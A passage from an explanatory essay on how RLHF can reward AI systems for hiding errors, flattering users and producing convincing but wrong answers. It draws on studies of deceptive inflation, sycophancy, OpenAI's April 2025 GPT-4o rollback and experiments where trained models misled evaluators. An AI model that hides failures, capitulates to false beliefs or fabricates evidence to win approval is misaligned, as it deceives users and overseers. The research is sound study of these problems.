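| It fails and the assistant hides the error | Nothing | −5 | −1 |

If half of all installations work, an assistant that shows its errors earns 1 on average and appears to earn 1. An assistant that hides them earns 0.5 but appears to earn 2.5, so RLHF favours hiding errors. Showing errors would look better only if the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability above 0.8.

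Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and on average it makes her overestimate its work more. The definition doesn't require intent. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the system wastes effort on preventing her from underestimating its work. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole hour with an adviser on last week's results, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In the software example, the evaluator distrusts a short log, so the assistant prints a long one that she would rather not read.

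Their main theorem assumes that each course of events always produces the same observation and that developers have unlimited comparisons. If the policy that RLHF ranks highest is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not tie with it, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences would avoid the problem, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

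The evaluator in this example wants a working installation, as the developers do. She prefers the empty log only because of what she believes about it. A developer can see from her ratings that she prefers empty logs, but the ratings would look the same if she just liked short logs.

Lang and colleagues proved that if the developers knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly and took them into account, her choices would determine the return function up to a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. If she considers the two cases equally likely and rates the log at 6, the returns could be 6 in both cases, or 12 with hiding and 0 without it. Her choices fit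 both pairs of returns, and a system trained on the second would learn to hide errors.

In other cases, such as the example with the long log, there is no ambiguity because the evaluator's choices and beliefs together determine the returns. Lang and colleagues ran four simulations with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the beliefs into account found it in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because they had predicted from their theory that some ambiguity would remain in that case. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Their proof of concept supports modelling beliefs, but only for very small problems in which the experimenters supplied the beliefs.

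### Modelling evaluators' beliefs

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code contains a security vulnerability. They discuss a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew about this mistaken belief could have interpreted their approval as approval of grasping.

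In this model, the true return of a piece of work is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about it. Her rating is the same sum, but over the features she believes are present. Suppose she rates a valid piece of code at 3 and overlooks a vulnerability in it. Her rating contains no information about how much she minds vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours them would fit it equally well. She then gives −2 to another valid piece of code, in which she does notice a vulnerability. If the developers know what she noticed each time, they can infer that validity is worth 3 to her and a vulnerability −5, and correct the return of the first piece from 3 to −2.

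Lang and Forré proved that developers can recover the true returns this way if every feature combination that actually occurs is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw. She can therefore make mistakes, but she must sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters. The developers also don't need her exact list of features. A richer model of her beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

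To build that model, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a capable language model to represent what actually happened, and the features of an adapted version to represent what the evaluator noticed. The adapted version might be an earlier, less capable checkpoint, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. One reason for doubt is that a language model's internal features sometimes indicate that a statement is false even when the model outputs it as true. Similarly, instructing a model to imitate a person could change its answers while its internal features still represent the flaws that the person would miss.

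### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from irrationality

All these proposals assume something about how evaluators turn goals and beliefs into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without such an assumption. They represent a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Two explanations of Alice's choice illustrate the difficulty:

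- Alice prefers vegetables and picks what she wants most.
- Alice prefers ice cream and picks what she wants least.

Both predict that she will pick vegetables, and if she uses the same rule all her life, they agree about every other choice too. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They did this in one line, by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. More observation doesn't help, because they already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

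In most scientific problems, many absurd theories fit the data, and researchers reject them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation in which Alice picks what she wants least is about as simple as the ordinary one. They also showed that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as one in which Alice wants nothing and just follows her policy, and another in which she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs.

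These results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that makes any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without a proof, that an explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

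A mild assumption that people usually pursue their goals rules out the implausible case where Alice picks what she wants least, but it doesn't distinguish between two sensible evaluators in the drug example. Suppose answer A's lead over B is the probability the evaluator gives to A being accurate minus the probability they give to B being accurate, plus some amount for any wish for good news.

| Evaluator | Probability that A is accurate | Lead from belief | Lead from wish | Total lead of A |
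|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hopes the drug works | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both evaluators choose A in 60 per cent of comparisons. Neither behaves strangely, so the developers cannot exclude either explanation as irrational.

### What assumptions and extra data can recover

Researchers using RLHF usually assume that evaluators see everything relevant and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues explain that, under these assumptions, unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant, which Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023. But this result removes the ambiguity by assuming that evaluators have no mistaken beliefs about what they are rating. In the drug example, a researcher who made that assumption and had unlimited comparisons would identify the lead of 0.4 precisely and attribute all of it to what the evaluator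 wants.

Marklund and Van Roy assume less. They imagine a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two clips of it moving on a grid. In the first, the robot steps to the left edge, for a penalty of 1. In the second, it moves toward the treasure, for a penalty of 2. The person may prefer the first clip if they believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. If this belief is false, and developers assume that the person knows the grid as well as they do, the developers will conclude that the person cares about reaching the left edge. But if the developers fit both a reward function and a value function to the person's choices, the value function will reflect the false belief and the reward function will remain correct.

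This works because a clip's score is the sum of the rewards during the clip plus the value of its final state. A clip that passes through state $s$ and ends in $s'$ has a score of $r(s)+V(s')$, and a clip that consists only of $s'$ has a score of $V(s')$. The difference is $r(s)$, whatever the person expects to happen after $s'$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the recovered reward function ranks complete futures as the person does if some reward function expresses the person's preferences between complete futures, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The person's beliefs about the world can be wrong, but they must stay the same throughout and imply that the effects of any clip eventually fade. In simulations, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the correct reward function from choices based on false beliefs.

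The theorem solves the problem of means and ends if people choose in this way. In chess, for example, it would let developers learn that a player wants to capture the queen only in order to win. But Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, his lecture notes, that people may divide the world into different states from the ones developers use, and developers then have to learn those states as well. The method also needs clips with intermediate steps. An evaluator comparing two complete answers to "Will this drug help?" usually sees each one as a single item, so there is no earlier reward to separate from a later expectation.

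For such questions, developers could vary what evaluators believe. Suppose they know that the hopeful evaluator's probability for A is 0.3, then show her new evidence that raises it to 0.7. Her lead for A rises from 0.4 to 1.2, and she now chooses it 77 per cent of the time. If $a$ is the weight she gives to accuracy and $w$ is the effect of her wish, the developers have two equations:

$$-0.4a+w=0.4,\qquad 0.4a+w=1.2.$$

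The solution is $a=1$ and $w=0.8$, so they have separated her wish from her belief.

The method fails if developers are wrong about how the evidence affected her. If she distrusts it and raises her probability only to 0.5, her lead for A is 0.8. Developers who still assume a probability of 0.7 will infer that $w$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.5. They will underestimate her wish and conclude that she cares half as much about accuracy as she does. They could ask her for her probability, but a person who hopes that a drug works may overstate it. Showing her the outcome before she rates the answers would leave less room for such errors.

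Assumptions and extra data can therefore help developers separate evaluators' goals from their beliefs, but the result is only as reliable as the developers' knowledge of what evaluators believed or how they chose, which they cannot check from ratings alone. Even if they separated the two completely, they would learn only that the hopeful evaluator gives A a probability of 0.3, and she could be wrong about that too.

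## Why a preference for agreement grows during training

Even when developers cannot separate what evaluators want from what they believe, they can measure one effect of mixing the two. They ask an AI system a trivia question, then repeat it and add a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A hesitant guess is little evidence, so a system that was right the first time should give the same answer again. If it switches to the user's wrong answer, it is sycophantic. Sycophancy is the best-measured case of human-goal bias because this test lets researchers keep the question and the facts fixed and change only what the user seems to want to hear.

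### Evidence that people reward agreement

Early evidence came from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for a cause in preference data that developers had already collected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Sharma's team found raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues report that this effect remained after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, which suggests that raters didn't prefer these answers only because users are often right.

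Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this preference in experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone who had described a dispute on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole and whom readers had voted to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the forum. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse or to disapprove of what the participant had done.

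The table shows how participants who received endorsement differed from those who received disapproval. Participants rated quality on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% | +0.64 points |
| Imagined dispute, with a human or AI named as the source | 801 | +43% | −21% | +0.90 points |
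| Own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +0.46 points |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received disapproval, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest. When the researchers told participants that a reply came from an AI, they thought less of it, but it influenced them just as much.

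The last column matters most for RLHF, because developers train on judgements of this kind. Participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologize. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as endorsement. It is therefore unclear whether people reward endorsement or punish criticism, but a reward model would learn the same difference in either case. The experiments are also less direct evidence about factual questions than Sharma's data, because the disputes concern right and wrong conduct, for which the forum's verdict is only a rough standard.

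### Agreement in current models

Cheng and colleagues also compared eleven models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, with people giving advice. The models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. They endorsed users' harmful plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, 47 per cent of the time.

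Newer models differ widely. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, four of them released in September 2026, on 969 opening messages based on real ChatGPT conversations. It checked the replies against nine rules, including one against unsolicited praise and one against going along with wrong or questionable claims. On average, the models broke the rule against praise in 54 per cent of the checks for it. Across all nine rules, Grok 4.7 failed 13.8 per cent of its checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6 per cent. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, failed 67.3 per cent.

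These totals include other faults, such as failing to disclose that the system is an AI. The researchers also selected messages that had led older models to break a rule, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation. The rates are better evidence that developers can change this behaviour than of how often a typical user encounters it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training, from five model families. Capitulation, a form of sycophancy in which the model drops its stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint from after pretraining. This suggests that capitulation arises in the later stages of training, but those include instruction tuning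 as well as RLHF, so the result does not by itself show that human ratings are the cause.

### How optimization multiplies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out how RLHF can turn a modest preference for agreement into a much larger change in behaviour. They start from the usual objective, the average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new policy is

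$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{t\,r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $t$ is the strength of the optimization. Dividing by $Z$, the average multiplier under the starting policy, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers with high rewards therefore become more likely at the expense of the others.

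In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses, wrongly, that it can. Suppose that 30 per cent of the starting policy's answers agree with the user and 70 per cent correct the mistake. Suppose also that agreement has a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0. At a strength of 1, training multiplies the probability of agreeing answers by $e$, about 2.72, and leaves the weight of corrections at 1. The weights become 0.815 and 0.7, so the share of agreeing answers is $0.815/1.515$, or about 54 per cent. Stronger optimization takes it further:

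| Strength $t$ | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 30% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 98% |

Their first theorem gives the size of the change for any rewards. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\, e^{t\,r}\right)}{Z}.$$

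The covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when agreeing answers have above-average multipliers. In the muscle example, it is $0.815 - 0.3 \times 1.515$, or 0.361. Dividing this by 1.515 gives the increase of 24 percentage points.

Since every answer either agrees or corrects, the numerator equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the starting share of agreeing answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers of agreeing and correcting answers. Sycophancy therefore grows on a prompt exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting policy almost always corrects the user. If 1 per cent of its answers agreed, the same rewards would raise that share to 2.7 per cent.

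This protection depends on how the system answers after the user expresses an opinion. A system may answer a plain question confidently but change its answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most models that had been trained further after pretraining gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

When optimization is weak, $e^{t\,r}$ is close to $1 + t\,r$, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of average rewards. The change is then approximately

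$$t\,p(1-p)\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the starting policy's answers. At a strength of 0.1 this gives $0.1 \times 0.21 \times 1$, or 2.1 percentage points, which matches the table. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap.

Under stronger optimization, average rewards can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise, because answers with exceptionally high rewards count for more. Suppose that every agreeing answer still has a reward of 1, but one correction in ten is excellent and has a reward of 5, while the rest have 0. The average correction has a reward of 0.5, and at a strength of 0.1 agreement rises slightly, from 30 to 31 per cent. At a strength of 1, the multiplier for an excellent correction is 148, and agreement falls to 7 per cent. If a few agreeing answers had exceptionally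 high rewards instead, agreement would rise.

Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-$N$ selection, the system writes $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(A,\, U^{N-1}\right),$$

where $U$ is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the system returns a correction only when all $N$ answers are corrections. Starting from 30 per cent, agreement rises to 51 per cent with two answers, 76 per cent with four and 94 per cent with eight. The formula for training describes an ideal optimum that real training only approaches, but the one for best-of-$N$ describes the procedure exactly.

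### From raters' choices to a reward for agreement

Optimization can amplify a reward for agreement but does not create one. To find where this reward comes from, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If $P$ is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing answer, the log-odds are $\ln\left(P/(1-P)\right)$. Their measure of bias, $B$, is the average of these log-odds over all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting policy produces each answer.

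They prove that when raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and developers have unlimited comparisons, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. The reward gap of 1 in the muscle example therefore corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time. When raters' choices make $B$ positive, the reward favours agreement on average, and the result for weak optimization implies that a little training makes the system agree more.

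How often agreeing answers win comparisons is not a reliable substitute for $B$. Suppose 80 per cent of agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 70 per cent of the time, while the other 20 per cent are grovelling and win only 2 per cent of the time. Raters choose agreement in 56 per cent of comparisons, but the grovelling answers score so low that the average reward for agreement is about 0.1 below that for correction. Weak optimization would then reduce agreement. If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, $B$ can also have the wrong sign, unless it is large compared with the reward model's errors on these pairs.

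Since $B$ measures agreement with whoever wrote the prompt, developers cannot remove the bias by balancing opinions in the data. If raters favour agreeable answers both to a user who exaggerates a danger and to one who dismisses it, the reward model would learn to reward agreement with either.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why $B$ might be positive. Raters may choose an answer because it seems supportive or saves the user embarrassment, even if they don't share the user's belief. This is human-goal bias. Or they may share the belief and choose the answer they think is true, which is not human-goal bias.

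If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is certain to hold the belief in question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. Product feedback such as a thumbs-up usually comes from the same user who asked the question.

### Tests on open reward models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions from SycophancyEval, which adds users' opinions and challenges to standard quizzes. The quizzes included 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 based only on the facts. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all based on human comparisons.

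The three reward models gave corrections the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was similar across the models and slightly greater when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?"

The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-$N$ selection to a version of Llama 3 that had not been through RLHF. As $N$ grew, the system agreed more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often on the others. They also found that a checkpoint trained from this version with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original over the full set of prompts.

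The figure of 30 to 40 per cent may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user could also produce warmer or more confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The best-of-$N$ test avoids this problem because the system wrote its answers without those instructions. But Shapira and colleagues used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the winning answers, so the theorem already predicts much of the result. The test also shows that a gap measured on one model's staged answers predicts what happens to another model's ordinary answers. The comparison before and after reinforcement learning comes closest to testing whether RLHF increases sycophancy, but it involves only one pair of models.

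### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account of the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

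Adding a new training signal can increase agreement even if the old signal doesn't change. In an invented example, the primary signal scores correction 1 point above agreement, while users' ratings score agreement 2 points above correction. If users' ratings have 20 per cent of the weight, correction leads by 0.4 points overall. If they have 40 per cent, agreement leads by 0.2. With a starting share of 30 per cent and an optimization strength of 1, training would reduce agreement to 22 per cent at the lower weight and raise it to 34 per cent at the higher one.

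OpenAI's tests did not stop the update's release. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers and released it. The user trial could hardly have corrected the problem, because it relied on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, which share the bias that the update had added to training.

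OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to hands-on testing.

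In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That might help if users come to regret bad advice. It would help less if the company measured satisfaction by whether people return, since participants in two of Cheng's experiments rated their likelihood of returning 13 per cent higher after receiving endorsement.

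OpenAI's account fits the theory of amplification well, but it is weak evidence for any particular cause, because the company called it an early assessment and published no figures on how much each change contributed.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y).$$

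On prompts that convey no false belief, the reward stays the same. The smallest penalty that prevents sycophancy from growing on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the muscle example, $m_1$ is $e$, $m_0$ is 1 and $t$ is 1, so the penalty is 1. This penalty cancels the reward for agreement, so the trained policy agrees 30 per cent of the time, as it did before training.

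They prove that, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting policy, this one is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty doesn't affect the relative probabilities of two corrections, or of two agreeing answers, so training can still favour a clear correction over a confusing one. But the penalty only stops agreement with the false belief from growing, and doesn't fix the 30 per cent of answers that were already wrong.

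The penalty is meant to leave correct agreement alone by applying only when the user is wrong, so developers have to know which beliefs are false. Suppose they mistake a true belief for a false one, on a prompt where the starting policy agrees 70 per cent of the time and agreement has a reward of 1. At a strength of 1, ordinary RLHF would raise this correct agreement to 86 per cent. A penalty of 1 would hold it at 70 per cent, and a penalty of 2 would lower it to 46 per cent. The penalty is easiest to use where developers can identify false beliefs reliably, but they need it least there because they could often reward the true answer directly.

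A separate penalty for each prompt would also require too much computation at scale. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps average agreement from rising but allows agreement to rise on some prompts and fall on others. Developers would also need a program to detect agreement, which people often express through framing or omission. A policy trained against such a detector may learn wordings that endorse the user's belief without triggering the detector.

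They did not test their penalty or measure how much it harms users who are right, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) that reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can provide such a signal. The experiment supports the basic idea but does not show whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

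### Other remedies

Giving a model more time to reason does not seem to help. Huang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 with four reasoning budgets, from 0 to 10,000 tokens, and it failed between 30.8 and 31.6 per cent of their checks each time. Extra reasoning gives a model no particular reason to drop a behaviour that training has rewarded. Larger models did moderately better within the Qwen3 series, where the failure rate fell from 65.1 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 54.9 per cent at 32 billion. Perez and colleagues had earlier found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. The two results are hard to compare because Huang's checks cover much more than agreement, but together they give developers little reason to expect that larger models will solve the problem.

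Changing an answer's style looks equally unpromising. In Cheng's experiments, a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce how much endorsement influenced participants' judgements.

Developers could instead change who rates the answers. Raters who judge answers to other people's questions are less likely to share the user's mistaken belief, which should reduce $B$ to the extent that raters reward their own opinions. They could still choose an answer because it is kind to the user. Shapira and colleagues also see their analysis as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by models, although models trained on human ratings may share the preference for agreement.

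In consistency training, which researchers applied to sycophancy in 2025, developers record the system's answer to a question without the user's opinion, then train the system to give the same answer when the opinion is included. In the muscle example, a system that answers the plain question correctly would learn to give that answer to the user who guesses wrongly. Unlike the agreement penalty, this method doesn't require developers to know which beliefs are false.

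The method also trains the system to ignore a user's correct suggestion when the system gets the plain question wrong. Developers therefore have to remove only the user's opinion from the prompt and keep any evidence the user provides, such as a test result or an allergy. Because the answer to the plain question serves as the standard, consistency training also cannot correct a false answer that persuades raters when the user has expressed no opinion.

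## Answers that convince evaluators without being correct

People also approve false answers when they have no opinion to defend and want only the truth. Suppose a pharmacist with no stake in a drug has three minutes to compare two answers to a patient's question about it. One states that about three in ten patients benefit. The other cites a trial of 412 people in which 71 per cent improved, but no such trial exists. If she has no time to look up the trial, she may well choose the second.

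The pharmacist's mistake comes from a false belief rather than a wish, so it is not human-goal bias. But optimization can amplify a reward for convincing falsehoods just as it amplifies a reward for agreement. Developers would still have this problem if they replaced every evaluator who has a stake in the answer with a neutral one.

### An experiment on reading and programming

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people who are trying to find the right one. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on tasks with known answers:

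- In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. It had to pick one of two options and argue for it.
- In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote a Python program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's automatic tests, of which there were 34 on average.

The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgments.

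Wen and colleagues used these evaluators only to measure the results, and used automated rewards for the training itself. In the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and one fitted to visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site later renamed Arena. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests per program.

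| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, evaluators of the reading task did worse than chance.

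Carelessness does not explain the change. Evaluators of the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and evaluators of the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the case, made more mistakes after the model was trained than before.

The outputs suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, and some of its arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, its invented evidence, including made-up statistics, looked relevant, and its arguments were consistent. The programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after RLHF, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed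 every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the true reward, which depended only on whether the answer was right or the program passed every test. Correctness increased, and the models' wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This supports their view that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

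### Whether the training reward matched human judgement

The experiment is informative about ordinary RLHF only if the training rewards resembled real evaluators' judgement. Wen and colleagues checked this for programs. The two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

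The reading task was less realistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. The training code also cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. In reruns of the original code, the trained models ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

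Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that people with limited time cannot check a long text either, and that developers with less computing power often shorten inputs. The first point has some merit, since 5,000 tokens take about a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. But an evaluator with the passage can at least search it for a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do.

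Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both the system and the reward model, and had the system reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they again left out the text that was missing from the original experiment but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

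They report no reward hacking in that last run because they count reward hacking only when accuracy falls while the reward rises. This result complicates their explanation, because if accuracy no longer fell even with the text missing, the missing text alone cannot have caused the fall in the original setup. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance also resembles Wen and colleagues' finding of more approval without more correctness. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so it is unclear whether the new model's wrong arguments would have misled anyone.

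Their objections to the programming task are milder. The code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In the longer version, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although it comes from only ten evaluators and has a p-value of 0.049.

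Together, the two studies suggest that RLHF teaches a system to persuade when sounding right is easier than being right. With the full passage, the newer model could earn more reward by answering correctly. Developers can often supply missing text, but the answer to the patient's question depends on the patient's future, which neither the system nor the evaluator can look up.

### Training on users' ratings

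Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they consider users' ratings more dangerous than paid evaluators' ratings. A system usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will rate its answer, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this risk earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They simulated the users with other language models, partly because experimenting on real people might have been unethical.

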